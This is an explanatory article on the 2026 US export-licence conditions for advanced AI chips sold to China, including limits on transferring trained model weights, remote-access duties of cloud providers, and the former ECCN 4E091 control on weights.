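# Export licence conditions on AI models trained with exported chips: limits on weight transfers and duties of cloud providers

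## What does an export licence for AI chips cover?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient abroad. The United States requires one to ship the fast processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems to China and some other countries. On its own, the licence covers the movement of the chips, but since January 2026 US licensing rules have also set conditions on who may later rent the chips over a network, receive a copy of an AI model trained on them, or use that model. A licence condition is a duty that the parties must accept to get the licence and fulfil to keep it valid.

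### One shipment and what follows from it

This example is invented, but each step is technically routine. A US exporter gets a licence and ships 1,000 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips to a data-centre operator in Shanghai. The operator installs the chips and rents them out. A software company in Shenzhen uses them remotely for two months to train a language model. It then copies the finished model to a third company, which runs it on its own machines and sells a service based on it. The exporter has dealt with the operator but may never have heard of the other two companies.

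The operator sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing power that customers use over a network without ever possessing the hardware. Customers can use it to train a model or to run a finished one, which is called inference. In training, software feeds the model a very large quantity of text or other data and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy or modify the model. In inference, the chips compute an answer from a question and the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months. Inference can run on far fewer, and they need not be the same chips or even the same make.

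Weights are also easy to carry. Llama 2 70B, a model NVIDIA uses to advertise the H200's speed, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

A government worried about this chain of events can try to control four things: the chip, the computing time, the weights, and the use of the finished model. The chip is a physical object that customs officers can inspect at the border. Computing time is a service. The Shenzhen company sends data and instructions to the chips in Shanghai, which stay where they are, and receives the results. The weights are a file, so the third company can get a copy without removing the original. Using the model transfers even less, because the third company's customers can send questions and receive answers without holding the weights.

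Control over one of these does not carry over to the next. Once training ends, the model no longer depends on the 1,000 chips, so the third company's copy would still work even if Washington recovered all of them. The government has the most leverage at the start, when the exporter and the operator both want something from it. With a licence condition, it tries to use that leverage to bind people later.

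### The vocabulary of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS has authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR". *Part 734* of the regulations defines these as including everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also include foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 10 or 25 per cent of their value, depending on the destination) and certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

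The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with US technology. It matters for AI chips because Nvidia designs its processors in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. An item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or that plant's major equipment, is such a product. The version for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The H200s in Shanghai therefore stay within BIS's authority after delivery. If the operator sells them to another Chinese company (an "in-country transfer") or sends them to a third country (a "reexport"), it may need a separate licence.

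An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if a provision of the regulations requires one. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit shows the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter shows the type of item, such as A for hardware, D for software or E for technology. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. BIS added an entry for the weights of some advanced models, 4E091, in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most places without a licence.

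The most important country group for AI chip exports is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Hong Kong counts as China, and the chip rules usually add Macau. Where a company is headquartered can matter as much as where the chips are shipped. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that its licence requirement also applies when a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau has a subsidiary operating elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore.

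Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports based on their purpose and recipient. End-use controls apply to items intended for particular activities, such as building missiles or running certain supercomputers. End-user controls depend on who will use the item, and can cover items that would otherwise need no licence. The best known is the Entity List, a register of named companies and organisations. Being listed can trigger a licence requirement for every item subject to the EAR, as in the case described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*. BIS can also combine the list with the foreign direct product rule. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries, the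 factories that make chips to other companies' designs, now need a BIS licence to send those entities the chips they ordered.

Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in October 2023. The chips it covered included very fast ones not designed or marketed for data centres.

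Everyone else has to apply, and their chances depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (15 January 2026) moved the H200 and comparable or slower chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, provided that the applicant certifies a list of facts and undertakings, some of them about trained models.

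This change to case-by-case review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 shipped to Shanghai from a warehouse in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, as does one shipped from California to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. This review does not guarantee approval, but BIS expected it to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

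### How the rules measure a chip

The chip rules need a number that separates an H200 from the processor in a laptop. The one they use is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined in its October 2023 rule as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models spend most of their computing time on exactly this. The factor of 2 is there because chip makers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a datasheet normally has the 2 in it already. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and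 multiplying by the length keeps a maker from getting a different score just by quoting its speed at another precision.

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The calculation must use the chip's speed for dense matrices, meaning tables of numbers in which the chip processes every entry. Many AI chips also have a "sparse" mode that skips some of the zero entries, and makers often advertise the higher speed this gives.

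For the standard version of the H200, Nvidia's specification lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks both figures "With sparsity". Sparsity doubles the nominal rate, so the dense figures are half as large: 1,979 at 8 bits, which is also the number in the hardware database evokernel-specs' *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, and about 989.5 at 16 bits. The TPP is then

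1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or equally 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Both instructions affect the result for the H200. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. The main threshold of entry 3A090 is 4,800, so the H200 would have fallen below it if the rule let the maker choose the precision. Using the advertised sparse speed would give a TPP of 31,664, far above the ceiling of 21,000 for the milder, case-by-case review in the January 2026 rule. The correct TPP is more than three times the 3A090 threshold and about three quarters of the case-by-case ceiling. The case-by-case policy also limits the speed at which the chip can exchange data with its memory to 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 reaches 4,800.

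TPP also adds up across chips, so the 1,000 chips in Shanghai have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million for a data centre's service to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and 758 H200s are enough to exceed it.

### Why a control on shipments left the later uses open

BIS introduced the first controls of this kind on 7 October 2022, with new classification numbers for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and end-use controls on supercomputers and on the production of advanced chips in China. The October 2023 rule, which revised these controls and took effect on 17 November, simplified the test for chips and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies headquartered in any of them. It also covered slower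 chips, from a TPP of 1,600, if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

In explaining the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already warned that advanced AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. But licence requirements still depended on the movement of the hardware. The EAR define a reexport, for example, as "an actual shipment or transmission" of an item, and a chip rented over a network does not move. BIS had for years held that such rental was not an export.

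*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. Michael Lawler, a Republican member of Congress from New York, told his colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access and that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later took much the same position. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the November 2026 rule, it explained that it issued the rule because cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible" to use advanced American computing power remotely, including through data centres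 outside the restricted countries.

Rented chips stay in a known building, and the operator knows that someone is using them. A rule about shipments is harder to apply to model weights. The Shenzhen company's model did not exist when the H200s cleared customs, so no shipping document could have listed it. To restrict where the weights could be sent, the US government had to set a condition in the chip licence or find a way to treat the weights as a controlled item in their own right.

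## What do the 2026 licence conditions say about trained models?

In January 2026 the US government put its conditions on trained models into the chip licence. An exporter that wants case-by-case review of H200 sales to China or Macau must make the certification set out in paragraph (dd)(1) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the EAR. Only one of its nine clauses, (vii), deals with trained models. One part of that clause restricts transfers of weights, and another restricts remote use of "any algorithm trained" on the exported chips.

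The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published several pages of explanation with the rule, but they do not mention model weights. BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, as the export control statute allows, so there were no official replies to comments that might have clarified the wording.

The exporter vouches in the certification for what the Chinese buyer and the buyer's customers will do, because paragraph (dd) does not require the buyer to sign anything. BIS applies a presumption of denial if the exporter neither files the certification nor commits to filing it before the chips leave the United States. BIS may check the certified statements by any method it finds appropriate. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* of "certification risk" and of the cost of collecting the information needed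 even to apply.

### The clauses on users, customers and models

Under clause (iv), the exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, nor for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List or under certain US sanctions, and that no one on that list or under those sanctions, and no military or military-intelligence end user, will get remote access to the chips.

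Some of these restricted parties are not named on any list. Under section 744.21 of the EAR, military end users include the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose activities are intended to support military end uses, which can include a private engineering firm. Clause (iv) does not stop an ordinary Chinese software company, which is not a restricted party, from renting H200s in Shanghai.

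The ban on remote access in clause (iv) covers fewer users than the rest of the clause because it leaves out the weapons-related users. For example, an institute that studies a civilian reactor outside international safeguards is not necessarily a military end user. To stop it from using the chips, BIS would have to rely on the more general statement that the chips are not for a nuclear end use, or on clause (v).

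Clause (v) covers know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the checks a company uses to establish who its customers are. The exporter must obtain a description of these procedures from the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the chips, and submit it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access for every use and user in clause (iv), including the weapons-related ones. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in its explanation, but the clause requires only a description and sets no minimum, so the quality of the checks depends on what the reviewing officials will accept.

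Clause (viii) requires a description of the consignee's physical security but does not mention computer security, although anyone stealing weights would probably copy them over a network. Such a theft would not obviously breach clause (vii), because the operator would not have transferred anything.

Clause (vi) requires the exporter to give BIS a list of the "intended" remote end users, meaning customers that will use the chips over a network. The list covers only customers that are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Country Group D:5 has more countries, including Myanmar and Sudan. Most tenants of a data centre in Shanghai will be Chinese, so the list will be close to a full customer list for the chips. The clause sets no minimum size, so even a start-up that rents eight chips for a weekend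 belongs on the list. Cloud operators sign up new customers all the time, but the clause does not require the list to be updated.

Clause (vii) applies if the ultimate consignee or end user provides IaaS, in other words rents out computing power. The exporter must then verify three things about "the ultimate consignee or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user", asking the consignee where it has to:

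1. It complies with clause (iv).
2. It will not transfer weights trained on the chips to an "end user not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS".
3. It will not "directly or indirectly" give a party described in clause (iv) remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The undertaking on weights covers possession and applies to every undisclosed recipient, while the undertaking on algorithms covers use and excludes only the parties in clause (iv). A bakery chain in Shenzhen could therefore use a chatbot trained on the H200s without anyone telling BIS, but someone would have to disclose the chain before it could receive a copy of the model. The difference makes sense because a chatbot's operator can later cut off a customer, but nobody can take back a copy of the weights.

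Clause (iv) restricts remote access to the chips. The undertaking on algorithms in clause (vii) goes further in one respect, because it restricts access to a model trained on the chips, even if that model now runs on Huawei processors.

The remaining clauses mainly concern supply. Exports to China must not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers, and the total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau may be at most 50 per cent of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export, but may test by sampling.

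### Disclosure, authorisation or both?

The "or" in the undertaking on weights is ambiguous. An operator could read it as requiring both a disclosed recipient and BIS's authorisation for a transfer, or only one of the two.

| The recipient and the transfer | If both are necessary | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed recipient, authorised transfer | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disclosed recipient, no separate authorisation | Forbidden | Allowed |
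| Undisclosed recipient, authorised transfer | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Undisclosed recipient, no authorisation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The grammar of the clause suggests that an operator needs both disclosure of the recipient and BIS's authorisation. Similarly, a sign that bans entry "with a dog or without a ticket" admits only people who have a ticket and no dog. The purpose of the clause, however, suggests that either is enough. If both were necessary, BIS's authorisation could not permit a transfer to any recipient missing from the licence, and BIS would have to review a disclosed recipient again after accepting it in the application. BIS more plausibly meant disclosure to be the normal route and authorisation to be the route for recipients who are identified later. A cautious operator would still disclose the recipient and ask BIS for authorisation.

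It is also unclear who can be "disclosed on the license". Clause (vi) requires the names of companies that will use the chips remotely. The third company in the earlier example, which receives the finished model and runs it on its own machines, never uses the chips, and no clause requires the exporter to name it. The exporter could volunteer the name, but the EAR define an end user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses the exported item, so a company that receives only weights is not an end user. The restriction on undisclosed end users would then not cover the recipients it seems to be aimed at, although BIS presumably meant it to cover anyone who receives the weights.

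The phrase "Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user" causes a similar problem. It probably means the tenant, since clause (vi) uses nearly the same phrase for remote customers, but the opening of clause (vii) refers to an end user that *provides* IaaS. If the phrase means the provider, the undertaking covers the operator in Shanghai but not the Shenzhen company that trains the model there, which is the company most likely to pass the weights on. Even if the phrase covers the tenant, a company that lawfully receives the weights without ever having rented the chips is neither a consignee nor an IaaS end user. Clause (vii) does not stop that company from passing them on. BIS could close this gap by attaching its own terms when it authorises the transfer.

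### Which models were "trained on" the chips?

Paragraph (dd) does not define "trained on". Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, is training in the ordinary sense. If a tenant fine-tunes all of a model's weights on the H200s, the new weights were trained on those chips.

A common, cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, that is often less than a hundredth of the original model's size. Because only the adapter was trained on the H200s, the undertaking would cover it but not the original model, which the tenant could pass on freely.

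The clause sets no minimum share of training on the exported chips, so read literally it covers even a model trained on them for a single hour. If a developer did 95 per cent of a training run on Huawei processors and the last 5 per cent on H200s, or the reverse, the model would be covered.

It sets no minimum size for the model either. ECCN 4E091, the former export classification for model weights, applied only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The 1,000 H200s in the earlier example have a dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second each. If they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 60 days, they perform

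1,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a fiftieth of the old threshold. Clause (vii) would cover the resulting model, and much smaller ones too.

The wording is narrow in other ways. In distillation, a developer has one model answer a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If the first model was trained on H200s and the second on other chips, the second model's weights were not trained on H200s, although much of its ability came from a model that was. Reinforcement learning offers another possible way around the clause. The model makes many attempts at a task, and software adjusts its weights according to how well each attempt went. Producing the attempts can take a large part of the computing, and a developer can do that on H200s while adjusting the weights on different machines. It is unclear whether this counts as training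 "on" the H200s.

### "Algorithm", and how long the duty lasts

An algorithm is, strictly, a procedure for calculating something, while training usually produces weights, which a procedure then uses. BIS probably meant "any trained model" or "any system with a trained model in it". Lawyers generally assume that different words in neighbouring provisions have different meanings, which would make "algorithm" the wider term here. It would then cover a product built around the weights, such as a fraud filter or a tool for sorting satellite images, whose user may not know it contains a model.

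However, the restriction on algorithms applies only to remote access. This matters because BIS long treated use and possession differently. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners use software on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The undertaking on algorithms restricts a similar kind of use by agreement.

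"Indirectly" covers the obvious evasion, in which a reseller buys access and sells it to an army. It may or may not cover a consultant who puts an army's questions to the model and delivers a written report, because the army then benefits from the model without having access to it.

The clause has no end date. It does not mention the licence's expiry, the resale of the chips or the age of the model, so on its face the duty lasts as long as the weights exist. The EAR generally requires records to be kept for five years, and after that the evidence of who trained which model on which chips may well be gone. Models become obsolete quickly, so the open-ended duty is less of a burden than it would be for a machine tool.

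### A laboratory that rents out nothing

The three undertakings in clause (vii) apply only if the buyer provides IaaS. They do not cover a Chinese laboratory that buys H200s for its own research and rents out no computing power. Paragraph (dd) does not prohibit such a laboratory from training a model on the chips and publishing the weights without telling BIS.

Clause (iv) still applies to the laboratory, but it concerns the chips. If a military research institute subscribes to the laboratory's chatbot and the chatbot runs on the H200s, BIS could argue that the institute has remote access to the chips because they process its questions. The laboratory could answer that a customer who types questions has no control over the chips. If the chatbot runs on other hardware, the ban on remote access does not apply, and BIS would have to show that the H200s themselves had been for a military end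 use. A cloud company's tenant that sold the institute the same service would breach clause (vii).

BIS may treat laboratories and cloud companies differently because it can examine a laboratory when it reviews the licence, whereas a cloud company's tenants change. This explains the stricter KYC terms better than the missing restriction on weights, since weights can be transferred as easily from a laboratory as from a rented server.

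BIS could narrow the gap by claiming that a laboratory that sells answers from its model provides IaaS. Paragraph (dd) does not define IaaS, and in its explanation BIS wrote of "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)", while a laboratory that sells answers is selling inference. That reading would stretch the usual meaning of IaaS, under which customers can run software of their own choice.

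Whether clause (vii) applies depends on the company's business, not on how it uses these particular chips. Alibaba rents out computing power and has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained a Qwen model on licensed H200s reserved entirely for its own use, the clause would still apply on a literal reading, and publishing the weights would probably breach it. Companies that rent out computing power, known as infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, are a large part of the likely market. Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as designed to allow more exports to IaaS providers in China and Macau.

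### One tenant, four outcomes

Suppose again that the operator in Shanghai has its licensed H200s, and that the exporter told BIS the Shenzhen company was an intended remote end user. The Shenzhen company trains a language model on the chips.

(a) It downloads the weights to its own computers. This is most likely permitted, because the company is the recipient and BIS knows about it, although an official who thinks that every transfer needs authorisation could object. The company might also argue that no transfer has taken place, because it controlled the weights all along. A tenant that signed up after the application is not on the list, so it needs BIS's authorisation to download its own model unless that argument succeeds. The same applies to a German tenant, which the exporter has probably not disclosed because clause (vi) does not ask for the names of German companies.

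(b) It publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can disclose every possible recipient on a licence, so this looks forbidden unless BIS authorises the publication. The company's best defence is that clause (vii) restricts only the provider of the service, though this does not help an operator that hosts the download page. The company could also argue that posting a file is not a transfer to any particular "end user", but the result is the same as sending everybody a copy.

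(c) It offers a public chatbot. The restriction on transfers does not apply because the weights are not moved, and the text permits the service for ordinary customers. But soldiers and the staff of companies on the Entity List can also use a public chatbot. The undertaking has no exception for a provider that did not know who its user was, and it does not specify how much checking is enough. A provider that screens its business customers and blocks known restricted parties is in a fairly good position. One that allows anonymous users could be in breach as soon as a soldier or an employee of a listed company logs in.

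(d) It sells access to a military end user. The text forbids this, whether the model runs on the H200s or other chips, and whether the company sells directly or through a reseller. The only real doubt is again whether the undertaking covers the tenant. If it does not, BIS would have to argue that the operator gave the access "indirectly", which is hard to do if the model is no longer on the operator's premises.

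### Did the November 2026 rule change the paragraph?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, apparently does not change the H200 policy or paragraph (dd). It amends ten parts of the EAR, including part 748, but neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes a change to either provision. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework that created ECCN 4E091. That framework had changed part 748, which may be why the November rule amends that part. A summary can omit small amendments, so an exporter would need to compare the two versions of the supplement to be certain.

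Clause (vii) still applies despite the removal of ECCN 4E091, because it rests on an undertaking about weights and does not depend on their classification. Large operators are also subject to the November rule's licence requirement for remote access, which applies to data centres "wherever located", including a large one in Shanghai with Chinese tenants.

### Licences and deliveries up to December 2026

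President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 13 January, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presented the new policy as the follow-up to that announcement.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must first be tested in the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*, points out that they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive for testing. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule.

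The US government eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reported terms are mostly about quantities. James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026) put the limit at 100,000 chips per company, or a million in total if all ten had the same limit.

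It is unclear how closely officials examined the KYC descriptions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This does not show that anyone skipped a check, but the pressure matters because clause (v) sets no minimum standard and leaves much to the reviewers' judgment.

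The bigger obstacle was in Beijing. Around the time the rule came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The trading-news site investingLive reported signals that the Chinese government would allow purchases only in "special circumstances" such as university research (*US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions*, 2026). On 14 July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). By then, the number of licensed buyers was growing (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

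The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The Chinese government was now granting import licences case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

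In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS's purposes the stored chips had already reached China, although they were not being used to train models there.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the price would have been $4,000 each, and an H200 normally costs several times as much. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with reports of several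 companies having 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

Even 10,000 H200s are enough to train a large model, so clause (vii) has had something to apply to since the summer. Its effect on demand is less clear. AsiaOne reports that Kress did not explain the halt, and the Chinese import limits are enough to explain the low deliveries even if no one objected to the KYC terms. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A few days later, Congress released information about the Commerce Department's approvals of Nvidia and AMD sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that exports of Nvidia chips to China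 needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

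## Can model weights be controlled as exports themselves?

The US government has tried once to control model weights as exports in their own right. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. The entry was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026.

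BIS singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Other developers can often read about a model's design or reverse-engineer its code, but to get equivalent weights they have to train a model on thousands of chips for months. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Because weights are easy to copy, BIS expected that it would struggle to stop them from spreading after a single leak.

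### How to count to 10²⁶

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as all the values a model learns in training. The operation count included the arithmetic of the first training run and any later training, including fine-tuning, but excluded data collection and preparation.

A technical note shows how to count, using a network with a single layer of N weights. Passing one piece of data through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data the total is

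operations = 6 × N × D.

In a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁶, while training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the threshold. ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received 10,000 H200s. Each company would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations with those chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

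BIS wrote that smaller models had "shown concerning capabilities", but controlling them would have achieved little because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had similar models. It also acknowledged that the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures.

The note also dealt with distillation, or training on another model's answers. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data to the new model's total. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a new model, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the entry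 covers the new model. The rule can be hard to apply because a developer who collects answers from a competitor's chatbot usually has no way of knowing how many operations went into it.

### Licences by destination

The licence requirement applied to every destination, so an American developer needed authorisation to send covered weights even to Canada. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 other listed places, which included Canada, Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

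BIS's explanation was inconsistent about the listed countries. In one passage, BIS announced a presumption of denial for every application involving weights, and in another it announced a presumption of approval for the listed countries. The regulatory text contained only the presumption of denial for companies from outside the list.

Most companies from the listed countries would not have had to apply for a licence, because an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization would have let them receive weights anywhere except in D:5 countries and Macau. A British company could therefore have kept a covered model in a data centre in Chile, but an Emirati company's subsidiary in London would have needed a licence.

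The exception came with security conditions, even for weights stored in an allied country. The holder had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If an interface's permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the holder could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined connection for purposes such as inference. Extracting a terabyte of weights in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, a rate that a chatbot with several hundred simultaneous users can easily exceed.

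Under the EAR, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent employees of US companies and of companies from the other listed countries. A Chinese engineer permanently employed by a Californian laboratory could therefore work with the weights without a licence, but a visiting researcher might have needed one.

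The new weight control did not restrict the use of models over a network, so customers in countries outside the list could still use American chatbots.

### Models that the entry left out

Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. A developer needed a licence to send a covered model to a customer in Brazil but could publish its weights worldwide without one. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", pointing to independent safety researchers and to small companies that build products such as translation software.

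BIS also left out closed models that were no better than the best open model, reasoning that no one would have reason to steal them. A developer had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. If its own model had taken fewer, the entry did not apply. The estimate could rise as better open models appeared, but BIS specified that it should not fall when training methods improved. Developers could make the assessment themselves, relying on official guidance or technical opinions, or ask BIS for a ruling.

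This exclusion could raise the threshold. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ was not controlled. Any developer, including a Chinese one that had never dealt with BIS, could raise the threshold by publishing a strong model.

Developers could train a published model further and keep the result unpublished without bringing it under the entry, as long as the added training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the estimated number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. With an estimate of 2 × 10²⁶, they could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

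### Weights made outside the United States

A model that a foreign company trains abroad is not of US origin, so BIS needed another basis for authority over it. It wrote a new foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a manufacturing plant, the chips as "major components" of that plant, and the weights as its product. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on the list of advanced computing items, any 4E091 weights the plant produced were also subject to the EAR, wherever they went.

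Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips were already subject to the EAR under the product rule for chips, so the new rule covered 4E091 weights produced in any foreign data centre that used them. BIS specified that a model already subject to the rule would remain so even if the developer trained it further on uncontrolled chips.

### Red flag 28

Cloud companies presented a different problem because they might no longer be involved by the time the weights were exported. Suppose an Indian company's subsidiary in California rents chips in Texas and trains a covered model on them. BIS did not regard the rental as an export, and the subsidiary receives the weights inside the United States, so the export takes place only when the subsidiary sends them to its parent in Bangalore.

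BIS responded by adding to its "red flags", a published list of warning signs that should prompt a company to ask questions before proceeding. Red flag 28 concerned providers of IaaS or other computing services that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries. BIS warned of a "substantial risk" that the customer would export the weights and that, if it did so without a licence, the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation.

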